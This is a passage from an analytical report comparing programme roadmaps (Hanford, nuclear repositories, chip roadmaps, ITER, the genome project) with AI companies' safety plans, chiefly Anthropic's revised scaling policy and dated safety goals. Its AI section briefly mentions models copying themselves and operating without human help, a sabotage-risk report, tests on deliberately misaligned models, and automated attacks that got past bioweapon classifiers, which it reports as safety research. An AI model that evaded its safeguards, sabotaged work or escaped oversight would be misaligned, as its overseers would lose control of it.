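| 2010 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2016 | 2023 | 2033 |
| Outcome | October 2025 | Not started |

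Some of these changes came from learning. The 1994 revision replaced cement with glass partly because the public did not trust cement to hold the waste. Other changes came from starting too early, a mistake also made in the weapons programmes that GAO studied. The department began building the plant in 2002, before the design was complete. In 2012 it stopped work on the building that would separate the waste, because engineers could not be sure that its tanks would mix properly or that hydrogen would not build up and explode. The department eventually bypassed that building with a simpler treatment system for the less radioactive waste, which made the 2025 start possible.

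Washington State could enforce the milestones, and it sued in 2008. From 2010 the department needed a federal court's approval to change the most important dates. This put more pressure on managers but could not solve the engineering problems, and the court had to set later dates in 2016. The pandemic brought further extensions.

The plant is now working. 610 KONA's *Hanford Celebrates Waste Treatment Milestone* reports that it had treated just over 250,000 gallons by October 2026, which is less than half of one per cent of the 56 million gallons in total. At September's rate of 39,000 gallons a month, treating all of it would take about 120 years, although the plant is still speeding up and the department plans to treat some of the waste in other ways, including with cement after all.

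Money is another constraint. The Washington State Department of Ecology, which regulates Hanford, calculates in *Cleanup Catchup* (2025) that the site needs $6.15 billion in 2026 to stay on course to finish cleanup by 2086. Tomorrow's World Today's *Multi-Billion Dollar Budget Approved to Turn Nuclear Waste Into Glass* reports that Hanford received a little over $3.2 billion.

### Why the results differ

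Adaptive staging only partly explains which programmes succeeded. Finland, which is furthest ahead, chose one method early and followed one timetable for four decades, which is closer to linear staging with strict gates. Canada has the most openly adaptive plan but is still at an early stage. Hanford's parties changed their plan constantly, and it was still 26 years late. None of these programmes clearly has all seven attributes that the National Research Council requires.

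Keeping alternatives is one part of the adaptive approach that does fit the record well. Finland had four suitable sites until 1999, while Sweden and Canada each kept two until the final choice. Finland also had a backup plan to bury its waste at home, which protected it when exporting waste became illegal. Congress, by contrast, gave up its alternatives in 1987 to save money, 15 years before it knew whether it could overcome Nevada's opposition.

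Local consent matches these outcomes even better. Finland and Sweden gave municipalities a veto, and Canada's NWMO promised to build only where it was welcome. All three countries have a site, whereas the United States overrode Nevada's objections and has none. But it matters who has to consent. Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, generally supported finishing the licensing process, while the state fought it. Finland and Sweden have no state governments that could block a willing town. Consent was also easier to get in towns that already had reactors, and payments helped.

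Another American repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, helps to separate these explanations. It has buried long-lived waste from nuclear weapons work in deep salt since 1999. The nearby town of Carlsbad wanted the jobs, and the state negotiated safeguards and kept some regulatory power. So the United States can open a deep repository, although this one takes no spent fuel and opened about ten years late. Winning consent did not prevent serious mistakes. In 2014 a drum burst underground and released radioactive material, closing the site for almost three years.

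Stable funding is probably important, but a large fund isn't enough. Nuclear companies in Finland and Sweden pay into funds reserved for waste, which have supported the work for decades. American electricity customers also paid into a waste fund, which grew to more than $40 billion, but the Department of Energy could spend only what Congress approved each year. The New Mexico repository also depended on annual budgets and still opened, so a protected fund isn't strictly necessary. But an annual budget can make a schedule meaningless, as at Hanford, which receives about half of what its regulator says it needs.

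Geology explains little about which sites were chosen. All four Finnish candidate sites had suitable geology, and reviewers did not reject the rock at Yucca Mountain. Finland did benefit from having bedrock similar to Sweden's, because it could adopt a method that Swedish engineers had worked on for years.

The size of the task explains the delays at Hanford better than the delays in burying US spent fuel. Finland plans to bury 6,500 tonnes of fuel and Sweden about 12,000, while the United States already has more than seven times as much as Sweden plans for. But Canada expects to bury roughly 100,000 tonnes, and it found a willing host. More fuel mainly means a larger repository and more years of operation. Variety is a bigger problem. Spent fuel is solid and fairly uniform, whereas Hanford's engineers have to treat liquids, sludges and salts whose composition differs from tank to tank.

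Willing hosts and spare sites are therefore the most plausible explanation for why three countries have chosen a location and the United States has not. Hanford did not need to find a host for its waste, and its delays came mainly from an immature design, difficult chemistry and too little money.

### Few cases, and waste that could wait

Five programmes are too few to measure the effect of any one of these factors, especially because the factors tend to occur together. Finland has a small industry, high public trust, local vetoes, protected funding and a modest amount of waste, so nobody can tell how it would have done without one of them. Finland and Sweden aren't independent cases either, since they share a method and much of the research behind it.

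Opening on time is also only part of success. No country has yet placed spent fuel in a permanent repository, and it may take thousands of years to learn whether the canisters last. The comparison can show which programmes kept making progress and which won permission, but not which one chose the safest design.

Above all, four of the five programmes could tolerate delay. Spent fuel has to cool for decades before burial anyway, and Finland's original schedule allowed about 40 years of storage. If a regulator needs another two years, the fuel can stay where it is at modest cost, as long as someone maintains and guards the store. That made it much easier for STUK to refuse to hurry, and developers of frontier AI may not have the same freedom. Hanford is the exception, because about a third of its tanks have leaked or are suspected of having leaked. Each missed date there means that radioactive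 liquid stays longer in old steel tanks a few miles from the Columbia River.

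## What do semiconductors, fusion and the genome project show?

Research programmes usually get their answers sooner than nuclear waste repositories do, so it is easier to check how well their roadmaps coped with a missing technique. Three large programmes published plans that anyone can now compare with what happened:

| | Semiconductor roadmap | ITER fusion project | Human Genome Project |
|---|---|---|---|
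| What was unknown | How to keep making the parts of a chip smaller | How a plasma behaves when fusion supplies most of its heat | How to read DNA cheaply enough |
| How the plan marked it | Red cells in tables of yearly targets | Stages of operation, with upgrades between them | Targets for cost and speed, with no method named |
| Major revisions | Every two years | 2010, 2016 and 2024 | 1993 and 1998 |
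| Result | The industry met many targets, often by unexpected methods, and the roadmap ended in 2016. | Research should start in 2034, 18 years after the original date. | The project finished in 2003, more than two years early. |

### The semiconductor roadmap

Chipmakers depend on suppliers who must start developing machines and materials years before a factory can use them. In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association began a shared 15-year roadmap. Industry groups from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and 839 experts volunteered for the 2001 edition, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001).

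The experts worked backwards from Moore's law, which they defined as a doubling of the number of components on a chip every 18 months. They asked what the industry would need each year to stay on that trend. A central committee set the main targets, partly because the specialist working groups tended to be too cautious. The groups then gave each target a colour:

- *White:* manufacturers know a solution and are optimising it.
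- *Yellow:* they know a solution that would work in a factory.
- *Red:* nobody knows such a solution.

The experts called the point where the red cells began the "Red Brick Wall". In 1999 they expected the industry to reach it by 2005. Two years later they changed the date to 2003, because companies were shrinking their chips faster than planned and would run out of known techniques sooner.

The 2001 edition names some possible solutions only as examples, to avoid discouraging new ideas. It also acknowledges that red could mean either that the industry would reach the target eventually, perhaps late, or that it would never reach it, for instance because another technique made the target irrelevant. Some readers ignored the colours and treated every number as certain, which the edition calls a serious mistake.

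The table compares four forecasts from 2001 with what happened. The figures for 2018 come from the successor roadmap, IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020). Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines on a chip, and a nanometre (nm) is a millionth of a millimetre.

| Item | Forecast in 2001 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New insulating material for the transistor's gate | Needed by about 2005, probably first in low-power chips | Intel introduced it in 2007, in fast processors. |
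| Transistors with a new shape, such as a raised fin | Possibly in production by about 2007 | Intel began production in 2011. |
| Half-pitch of memory chips | 22 nm in 2016 | 18 nm in 2018 |
| Gate length in fast processors | 9 nm in 2016 | 20 nm in 2018 |

The forecast for memory chips was remarkably accurate for one made 15 years ahead. The experts also correctly identified the problem with the gate insulator, which had become so thin that current leaked through it, and their timing was off by only about two years. But they were wrong about which chips would need a new insulating material first.

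The gate-length target is one of those the industry never reached. By changing the shape of transistors, engineers could improve them without making the gates so short. A reviewer who checked only that target would record a failure, even though chips kept getting better.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers print patterns on silicon with light, a process called *lithography*. Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. By the early 2000s the industry was using a wavelength of 193 nm, and a leading candidate to replace it was extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb EUV, so engineers had to build machines that work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. They also needed a much brighter light source than anyone had.

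EUV's backers hoped to use it in production before 2010, but it took about a decade longer:

| Year | Position of EUV |
|---|---|
| 2001 | It appears on industry roadmaps as a future option. |
| 2011 | It is the front runner to replace the older light. |
| 2015 | Companies have pilot machines, but these are still too slow and unreliable for mass production. |
| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC bring it into volume production. |
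| 2020 | The successor roadmap changes many targets to white or yellow because EUV now works in factories. |

The semiconductor roadmap showed that the industry was delaying its choice of printing method, but could not make it choose. For chips with a half-pitch of 22 nm, the industry had to choose by the end of 2012 to leave enough time to prepare factories. *ITRS lithography roadmap* (Neisser and Wurm, 2012) found that the options for processors and one main type of memory had not narrowed since 2009. Neisser and Wurm's 2015 review of the same title reported that improvements to EUV machines were still taking longer than expected.

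While EUV was late, chipmakers kept shrinking their products with the light they already used. They put water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image, and they printed a single layer in several steps. ITRS (2015) estimated that multi-step printing of lines could continue until at least 2018 and possibly 2022. It was expensive, but it meant that no company had to stop work.

*Major themes at SEMI ISS Europe* (Frazzoli, April 2019) reported that Samsung and TSMC would use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography on more than 1,000 wafers a day that year, after 33 years of development. A manager at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, told a conference covered by Semiconductor Digest that ASML had spent almost two decades on the technology. Few companies could have paid for such long development without large profits from older machines.

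### Why the semiconductor roadmap ended

The last edition of the ITRS appeared in 2016. By then only four companies made the most advanced chips, down from about 20 at the start of the century. Those four could make private arrangements with their suppliers and had less reason to share their plans. Shrinking a chip also brought smaller benefits than before. Processor speeds had levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, and makers of phones and data centres wanted different improvements.

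The names of the targets had also lost their physical meaning. Chip generations were once named after a measurable dimension, but by 2020, according to the IEEE roadmap, chips of the "5 nm" generation had a minimum half-pitch of 15 nm. A company could therefore announce the next generation on time without reaching the dimension in the generation's name.

IEEE, a professional association of engineers, started the successor roadmap in 2016. It covers whole computing systems as well as chips, and it kept the colour code.

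It is hard to know how much the ITRS contributed. Moore's law had held for more than 25 years before the first roadmap, and companies had strong commercial reasons to continue it. In the late 1990s the industry began introducing a new generation about every two years instead of every three, possibly because companies treated the roadmap's dates as deadlines to beat. But demand for personal computers was also booming.

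### ITER's changing schedule

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. ITER is a *tokamak*, a ring-shaped machine that holds extremely hot gas, or plasma, in a magnetic field. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building it together in southern France. According to Physics World, its main aim is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power for 400 seconds while heating the plasma with 50 megawatts.

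About a fifth of the fusion power, or 100 megawatts, would stay in the plasma as heat. The plasma would then supply two-thirds of its own heating (100 of 150 megawatts), which no tokamak has yet achieved. The best fuel is a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, so the most important scientific milestone is the start of work with that fuel.

| Plan | First operation | Deuterium-tritium fuel | Approximate construction cost |
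|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | Early 2020s | €5 billion |
| 2010 | 2019, later 2020 | 2027 | €15 billion |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 | €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | €5 billion more |

The costs are rough because the members mostly contribute finished parts and keep their own accounts.

The 2016 plan introduced a staged approach, in which periods of experiments would alternate with upgrades until the machine was ready for deuterium and tritium (FuseNet, *ITER council confirms new first plasma date*). This lowered the cost and risk of reaching the first milestone but made it less useful. The "first plasma" planned for 2025 would be only a brief, low-energy test of "relatively minimal scientific value" (ITER, 2024).

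Managers dropped that test in 2024. They now plan to start with a more complete machine and do 27 months of research. This delayed first operation by about nine years, but full magnetic energy by only three, from 2033 to 2036. The date for fusion with deuterium alone stayed at about 2035. Someone who tracked only one of these dates could therefore greatly overestimate the delay or miss it entirely.

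The 2024 plan contains both revision and slippage. Replacing beryllium with tungsten on the wall that faces the plasma and allowing more time to test the magnets are sensible revisions. But a presentation by ITER's Becoulet lists late deliveries, poor quality, trouble with the regulator, the pandemic and "unrealistic plans" among the reasons for the new schedule. The project's director general, Pietro Barabaschi, also called the earlier planning "too optimistic", according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. None of these causes is a discovery about fusion. ITER has not yet reached the experiments its members are building it for, so its schedule has so far depended on manufacturing, assembly and management.

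Progress has improved since then. ITER's governing council has let managers use the 2024 plan as a working schedule, and ITER (2026) gave no new dates after the council met in June 2026. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that a month later workers installed the sixth of nine large sections of the reactor chamber almost six months early. ITER (2025) reported that work was slightly under budget. These signs are encouraging, but managers had just extended the schedule, which made it easier to finish work early.

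### Other routes to a fusion power plant

Europe's fusion laboratories published a roadmap in 2012 and revised it in 2018. Both editions plan for DEMO, a demonstration plant that would supply electricity to the grid. Engineers can develop DEMO's design before ITER produces results, but construction effectively has to wait until ITER's experiments show how a self-heating plasma behaves. ITER will also test components that make tritium, which a power plant has to produce for itself. The target was electricity by 2050 in the 2012 edition and soon after 2050 in the 2018 edition. Since 2010, the planned start of ITER's deuterium-tritium work has been delayed by 12 years, which also delays the evidence needed for DEMO.

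In its December 2026 fusion strategy, the European Commission proposed two test facilities, one using magnets and one using lasers, that countries would develop in parallel with ITER. The Commission's *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition* (2026) says interested member states should pay for them. According to World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026), the Commission wants both operating by the early 2030s, before ITER begins research. This timetable looks ambitious because neither facility has a site yet.

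The strategy's main date, 2034, is when the Commission promises to have a framework that would allow companies to build the first commercial fusion plants. It could keep that promise without anyone producing electricity from fusion. The date is easy to misread, and UA.News' *EU unveils strategy for commercial fusion power plants by 2034* suggests that the plants themselves will exist by then.

The US Department of Energy's fusion roadmap of October 2025 gives private companies the leading role. It sorts research into tasks for the next two to three years, three to five years and five to ten years, and covers problems the companies share, such as materials and fuel. Companies would use the results to build fusion plants in the 2030s, without waiting for ITER. The roadmap doesn't commit the government to any level of funding, so its dates depend on future budgets.

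The department also pays some companies by results. In 2023 it chose eight for a programme that began with $46 million. Each agrees on a series of technical milestones and business goals and receives public money only after experts confirm that it has met one. The government therefore supports several designs at once and risks little on each. However, a company can earn a payment for a good magnet and still never build a working power plant. Companies also postpone their own deadlines. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, one of the eight, moved the planned start of its test reactor from 2025 to 2027.

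### The Human Genome Project

The US government launched the Human Genome Project in October 1990, and laboratories in Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China also took part. The project aimed to read all three billion bases, or chemical letters, of human DNA within 15 years for about $3 billion. Scientists could already sequence DNA with a method Frederick Sanger published in 1977, but it cost a few dollars per base. At $3 per base, sequencing alone would have cost $9 billion, three times the budget.

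The planners therefore postponed most of the human sequencing. They began with maps of the genome and with simpler organisms such as yeast. They also set a cost target of 50 cents per base, without specifying how researchers should achieve it. At that price the whole sequence would cost $1.5 billion.

| Plan | Main targets | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Make a genetic map with 600 to 1,500 markers by 1995. | Researchers finished a map with about 3,000 markers in 1994. |
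| 1993 | Sequence 80 million bases from all species by 1998. | They finished about 180 million human bases and 111 million from other species. |
| 1998 | Produce a draft of the human genome by the end of 2001 and finish it by the end of 2003. | They announced a draft in June 2000 and finished in April 2003. |
| 1998 | Reach 500 million bases a year, at less than 25 cents each. | By late 2002 they could sequence 1.4 billion a year, at less than 9 cents each. |

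Leaders of the Human Genome Project replaced its first five-year plan after three years, because mapping was ahead of schedule and they better understood what large-scale sequencing would require. The new plan aimed for a capacity of 50 million bases a year by 1998. At that rate, sequencing the human genome would take 60 years, so the project clearly still needed a large increase in capacity.

By October 1998, more than half of the Human Genome Project's planned time had passed, and researchers had finished only about 6% of the human sequence. But sequencing was quickly becoming cheaper and faster, and these trends were a better guide to the finishing date than a straight-line projection from the share already done, which would have suggested failure. Pilot projects that began in 1996 had tested whether laboratories could sequence long stretches of DNA accurately, and managers later concentrated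 the money on the most productive centres.

Researchers on the genome project kept Sanger's basic chemistry for reading DNA, although many people had expected the project to need a completely new method. They improved almost everything else in the process, using fluorescent dyes, robots and better software, and replacing slabs of gel with machines that ran DNA through many thin tubes at once.

Competition put more pressure on the public project in May 1998, when the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for $200–300 million. The public project divided the genome into large pieces with known positions and then sequenced each piece. Celera planned to break up the whole genome at once and have computers put the fragments in order.

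Five months later the public project's leaders published the 1998 plan, which moved the completion date from 2005 to 2003 and added the rough draft. In March 1999 they revised the schedule again, bringing the draft forward to spring 2000. Both sides announced drafts together in June 2000 and published them in February 2001.

Celera probably brought the draft genome forward by about 18 months. Its effect on the final date is less clear, because sequencing was becoming cheaper anyway. Celera and the public project weren't fully separate. Celera used the public project's data, which laboratories posted online within a day, and its parent company sold the same fast machines to both.

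The genome project was also able to finish early because its definition of "finished" left out the parts that nobody yet had a technique to sequence. Project leaders had published this definition, so the omission was not hidden. They aimed to sequence 95% of the parts of the genome that contain genes, and they achieved 99%. About 8% of the whole genome, mostly repetitive stretches, was still missing until other researchers completed it in 2022.

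### Short feedback cycles and one large machine

Researchers on the genome project could learn from each day's work because a sequencing run took hours. Centres could compare their costs per base, and if one laboratory fell behind, managers could give its share to another. Chipmakers waited longer for results, but they could also measure each attempt, and they could keep using older light sources when extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography was late.

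ITER has far fewer chances to learn. Its members signed their agreement in 2006 and, on the current schedule, will start deuterium-tritium experiments 33 years later. They also need almost all the parts before they can begin. Barabaschi (2025) describes repairs to the joints of the reactor chamber and to cooling pipes. Workers had to lift out a section of the chamber that they had already lowered into place, and the rest of the assembly had to wait.

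A long project can also miss out on inventions made elsewhere. Engineers settled ITER's main magnet design before newer superconducting tape became available in large quantities. The tape allows stronger magnets and therefore smaller tokamaks, and several private companies now use it. ITER's managers could not have switched to it without redesigning much of the machine.

Fast feedback is not enough by itself, though. The National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory, can repeat a fusion experiment within days or weeks. Its managers aimed by September 2012 to get more energy out of the fuel than the lasers delivered, but they succeeded only in December 2022. They had many attempts, but their computer models had wrongly predicted how the fuel would behave.

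The three programmes also began with different problems. Genome researchers had a method that worked and needed to make it cheaper. Chipmakers had already made decades of steady improvements and had large profits to spend on further ones. Fusion researchers needed to create conditions that nobody had yet studied, so their problem was the most like that of a programme whose key techniques are unknown. Short cycles probably helped the two faster programmes, but their tasks were also easier to divide into small steps.

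### The roadmaps that people forget

These programmes are a poor sample because they were chosen for their fame. Successful roadmaps are commemorated and written into histories, and officials are happy to explain how they worked, but few people write about the roadmap of a programme that quietly lost its funding.

Suppose governments publish 100 roadmaps and 20 succeed. If researchers study 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, their sample will contain 16 successes and 8 failures. Its success rate will be 67%, although the true rate is 20%.

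The available cases probably make roadmaps look more effective than they are, because failed roadmaps are easier to miss. In 1980 the US Congress passed a law that aimed for a working demonstration fusion plant by the end of the century, but it never provided the money to carry it out, and nobody built the plant. That failure is now largely forgotten. ITER is also late, but it still attracts attention because it costs more than €20 billion.

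A fairer study would start with every technology roadmap published in one year, such as 1995, and follow each one to its end. It would also need similar programmes without roadmaps, because a high success rate might only mean that planners write roadmaps for problems already close to a solution.

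## What became of the dated safety plans of AI companies?

AI companies began publishing safety plans in 2023. Two of the earliest, from OpenAI and Anthropic, appeared within three months of each other. OpenAI set a deadline for solving alignment, while Anthropic set no dates and tied its safeguards to what its models could do. By early 2026, each company had dropped the central promise of its plan.

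### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), an idea borrowed from biology laboratories, which take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

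Anthropic (2023) described these two levels in detail and made two promises about the higher ones. It would define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, those for ASL-5 before an ASL-4 model, and so on. It would also pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for their level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement about the British government's proposals, the company called this second promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

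Anthropic made an if-then commitment, knowing that a missing technique might force it to stop scaling. It admitted that developers could not generally produce positive evidence that a model was safe, and that doing so might take breakthroughs. When it announced the policy, it gave the example of studying a model's internal workings to show that the model was unlikely to do something catastrophic. Anthropic hoped the commitment would speed up such research, because solving the safety problem would allow it to continue scaling.

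Anthropic did not specify how long a pause could last or which safeguards ASL-4 would require. No outside body had to agree that Anthropic had met a level's requirements.

Anthropic revised the policy three times in the next two years. The table draws on the company's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) and the changelog in the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
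|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | It extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. | It had finished its latest round three days late and thought that hurrying made the tests worse. |
| March 2025 | It dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. | Dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. |
| May 2025 | It no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger at this level. |

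Each reason is plausible, but all three changes made the policy easier to satisfy. The timing of the second is also revealing, because Anthropic dropped its promise about two months before it put its ASL-3 safeguards into use in May 2025, and the promise would have required ASL-4 tests by then. Anthropic had described some of the abilities in biology and AI research that would call for stronger protection. But it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

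### OpenAI's four-year deadline

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The company gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, test it thoroughly, and then run it on a very large scale to solve the rest of the problem.

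OpenAI said that success would include convincing other experts in machine learning and safety that it had solved the problem, a stricter standard than most companies set for themselves. But it published no milestones for the years between 2023 and 2027, so outsiders could not tell after one year whether the team was on course. It also did not say when the team would receive its computing power, or whether OpenAI would keep building more capable models if the team failed.

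The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%.

OpenAI does not appear to have given the 2027 deadline to anyone else. A finding that the problem needed ten years, or that an automated researcher was the wrong approach, would have justified a new plan. Nobody announced such a finding, so this was slippage by the definitions used for other programmes.

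### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 essay had made the case for if-then commitments, led the rewrite.

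The new version of Anthropic's safety plan separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, protecting models against theft by hostile states is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also stopped listing safeguards for levels further ahead, because it had found such lists too rigid. It now recommends that developers of very capable systems make a strong argument that catastrophic harm is unlikely, but it does not prescribe how.

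Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. The first is that nobody can tell exactly when a model crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but the models might still be little help to someone making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

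Anthropic also had trouble judging whether its models had crossed its threshold for AI research. Under its old policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026 it decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed both the threshold and the obligation. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

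The second reason is that governments acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped and put more weight on competitiveness than on safety. The third is that one company cannot build some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that nobody can yet protect a model against the most capable state attackers.

These reasons support the new policy's broader argument that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. In 2023 Anthropic took nearly the opposite view. It said that the dangers of other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because reasoning otherwise could start a race to the bottom. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets the company consider rivals' models when it justifies going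 ahead, if its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, approve the risk assessment.

The argument has some force, since a pause by one company might do little good, but every developer can make the same argument about the others.

### What remains of the pause

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams:

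- If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else in building such a system, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it loses its lead.
- If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match them before continuing.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A pause would probably hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which the company also used to justify the rewrite. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it may pause in other cases too, and the July edition of the policy says it would "strongly consider pausing" in them, but neither statement obliges it to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi advises readers to treat the document as a plan of action, not a set of commitments.

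Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny, and keeping it would have shown everyone that the company took the danger seriously. A report that admits high risk but justifies release will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new transparency.

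Williams and Freund doubt, however, that Anthropic would ever have paused. Since October 2024, an escape clause in the policy had let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly. They prefer the third. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it would have had such serious consequences for the company.

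Their case for honesty is convincing, but it shows only that Anthropic was right to stop making a promise it would not keep. It doesn't show that the replacement protects the public as well, which depends largely on how the company treats its new goals.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated, non-binding goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company hopes announcing them will push its departments to cooperate on work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. It says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot achieve it.

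Anthropic (2026) records every change in a numbered log. A separate archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), keeps the old wording and dates, and usually how confident the company was of success. Few of the older programmes made their revisions this easy to follow.

The company set its first goals on 19 February 2026. By late November the log had 12 entries:

| Logged in 2026 | Goal | What Anthropic reported | Type of change |
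|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Start one to three ambitious security projects by 1 April | It started two and set further dates for them. | Met |
| 2 April | Write an internal report on keeping customers' data by 1 April | It finished the report on 29 March. | Met early |
| 5 May | Decide whether to set another goal on customers' data | It decided not to. | Retired |
| 5 May | Finish the first phase of an isolated-network project by 15 May | It moved the date to 30 September. | Postponed |
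| 8 July | Publish proposals for policymakers by 1 July | It counted a framework dated June. | Met |
| 10 July | Publish changes to Claude's constitution within 90 days | It changed the event that starts the 90 days. | Redefined |
| 29 July | The isolated-network project | It corrected a mistyped date. | No real change |
| 19 October | Complete work on both security projects by 30 September | It "broadly achieved" this. | Met, with omissions |
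| 19 October | Improve security across the company by 1 July 2027 | It added goals for data centres and computing platforms. | Added |
| 19 October | Find weaknesses in safeguards better than outsiders can, by 1 January 2027 | It finished on 6 October. | Met early |
| 19 October | Uphold Claude's constitution, by 1 October | It withdrew the goal. | Retired |
| 19 October | Two new policy goals | They are due on 15 December 2026 and 15 January 2027. | Added |

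Six substantial goals were due by then, counting the two security projects separately. Anthropic met four of them roughly on time and a fifth after postponing it by four and a half months. It retired the remaining one with part of the work undone. It also met a seventh goal almost three months early.

### The goals it met

Some of these goals were easy to meet, because a company can start a project or write a report without making anything safer. The follow-up on customers' data was easier still, because Anthropic had promised either to set a new goal or to announce that it would not. Similarly, its goal for January 2027 is to publish proposals for how governments could control the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to. The December goal is more definite, a proposal on how governments can help independent evaluators get deeper access to AI companies.

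Whether Anthropic met its July policy goal depends on who judges it. The company had promised proposals for managing AI risks globally. The framework it counted towards this goal, Anthropic (2026), is addressed mainly to the US federal government, though the company says that many of its principles apply elsewhere, so a strict judge might have given only partial credit.

The goal Anthropic met early was much more demanding. The company pays outsiders who find ways past its *classifiers*, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and it wanted an internal method that would do better than all those outsiders together. Its automated system attacked three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, using the same eight questions the outsiders had worked on. It beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of classifier and question, and matched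 it in the other. It took one or two days, whereas the public contests had taken weeks or months.

That is a real result, and the test was chosen in advance. But Anthropic judged the attempts itself and had not yet published the details. The reported comparison also left out chemical weapons, which the original goal covered. The best single attempt on each question is only a rough measure of what hundreds of people can find together, since they may discover many different weaknesses.

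Anthropic had rated its confidence in this goal as moderate, but it already had a technical approach it expected to work. The success is therefore weak evidence of how well the roadmap would work when nobody has yet conceived the technique it needs.

### The postponed security project

One of the two ambitious security projects was to examine what Anthropic's research would look like on networks isolated from the outside world. The first phase was to list the necessary components and estimate the cost and time. On 5 May, ten days before this phase was due, the company moved the deadline to 30 September because it wanted the staff to work on its general security goal instead.

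Anthropic explained the change before the deadline passed and named the work that would benefit. It made the change because its priorities had shifted, not because it had learned anything that made the original date wrong, so this was slippage, though defensible. The company also mentioned early doubts that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

By October the company had built prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The work had evidently made at least part of the idea look more practical, which is a good reason to finish a feasibility study before giving up on an approach. The company had done little on physical security, which the project was also supposed to explore. The goal is marked "broadly achieved" in the log, which reflects this shortfall, but is listed simply as completed in the archive.

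The second project produced a prototype that checks whether an AI system's outputs come from the expected model, so that Anthropic would notice tampering. While building it, the company began signing all its internal model traffic, which has already exposed one harmless fault. It also renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it had learned that several methods could serve the same purpose.

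### The retired alignment goal

The only dated alignment goal was due on 1 October 2026. It concerned Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its models to behave. The goal had several parts, and Anthropic reported on them when it withdrew the goal 18 days after the deadline:

| Part of the goal | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | Done |
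| Assess whether models behave in line with it | Done for all assessed models |
| Use evidence from inside the models in these assessments | Done in all recent reports on new models |
| Test the company's safety arguments thoroughly, for instance on deliberately misaligned models | Done less extensively than it had intended |
| Check a representative sample of training data against the constitution | Done at first, then no longer routinely |

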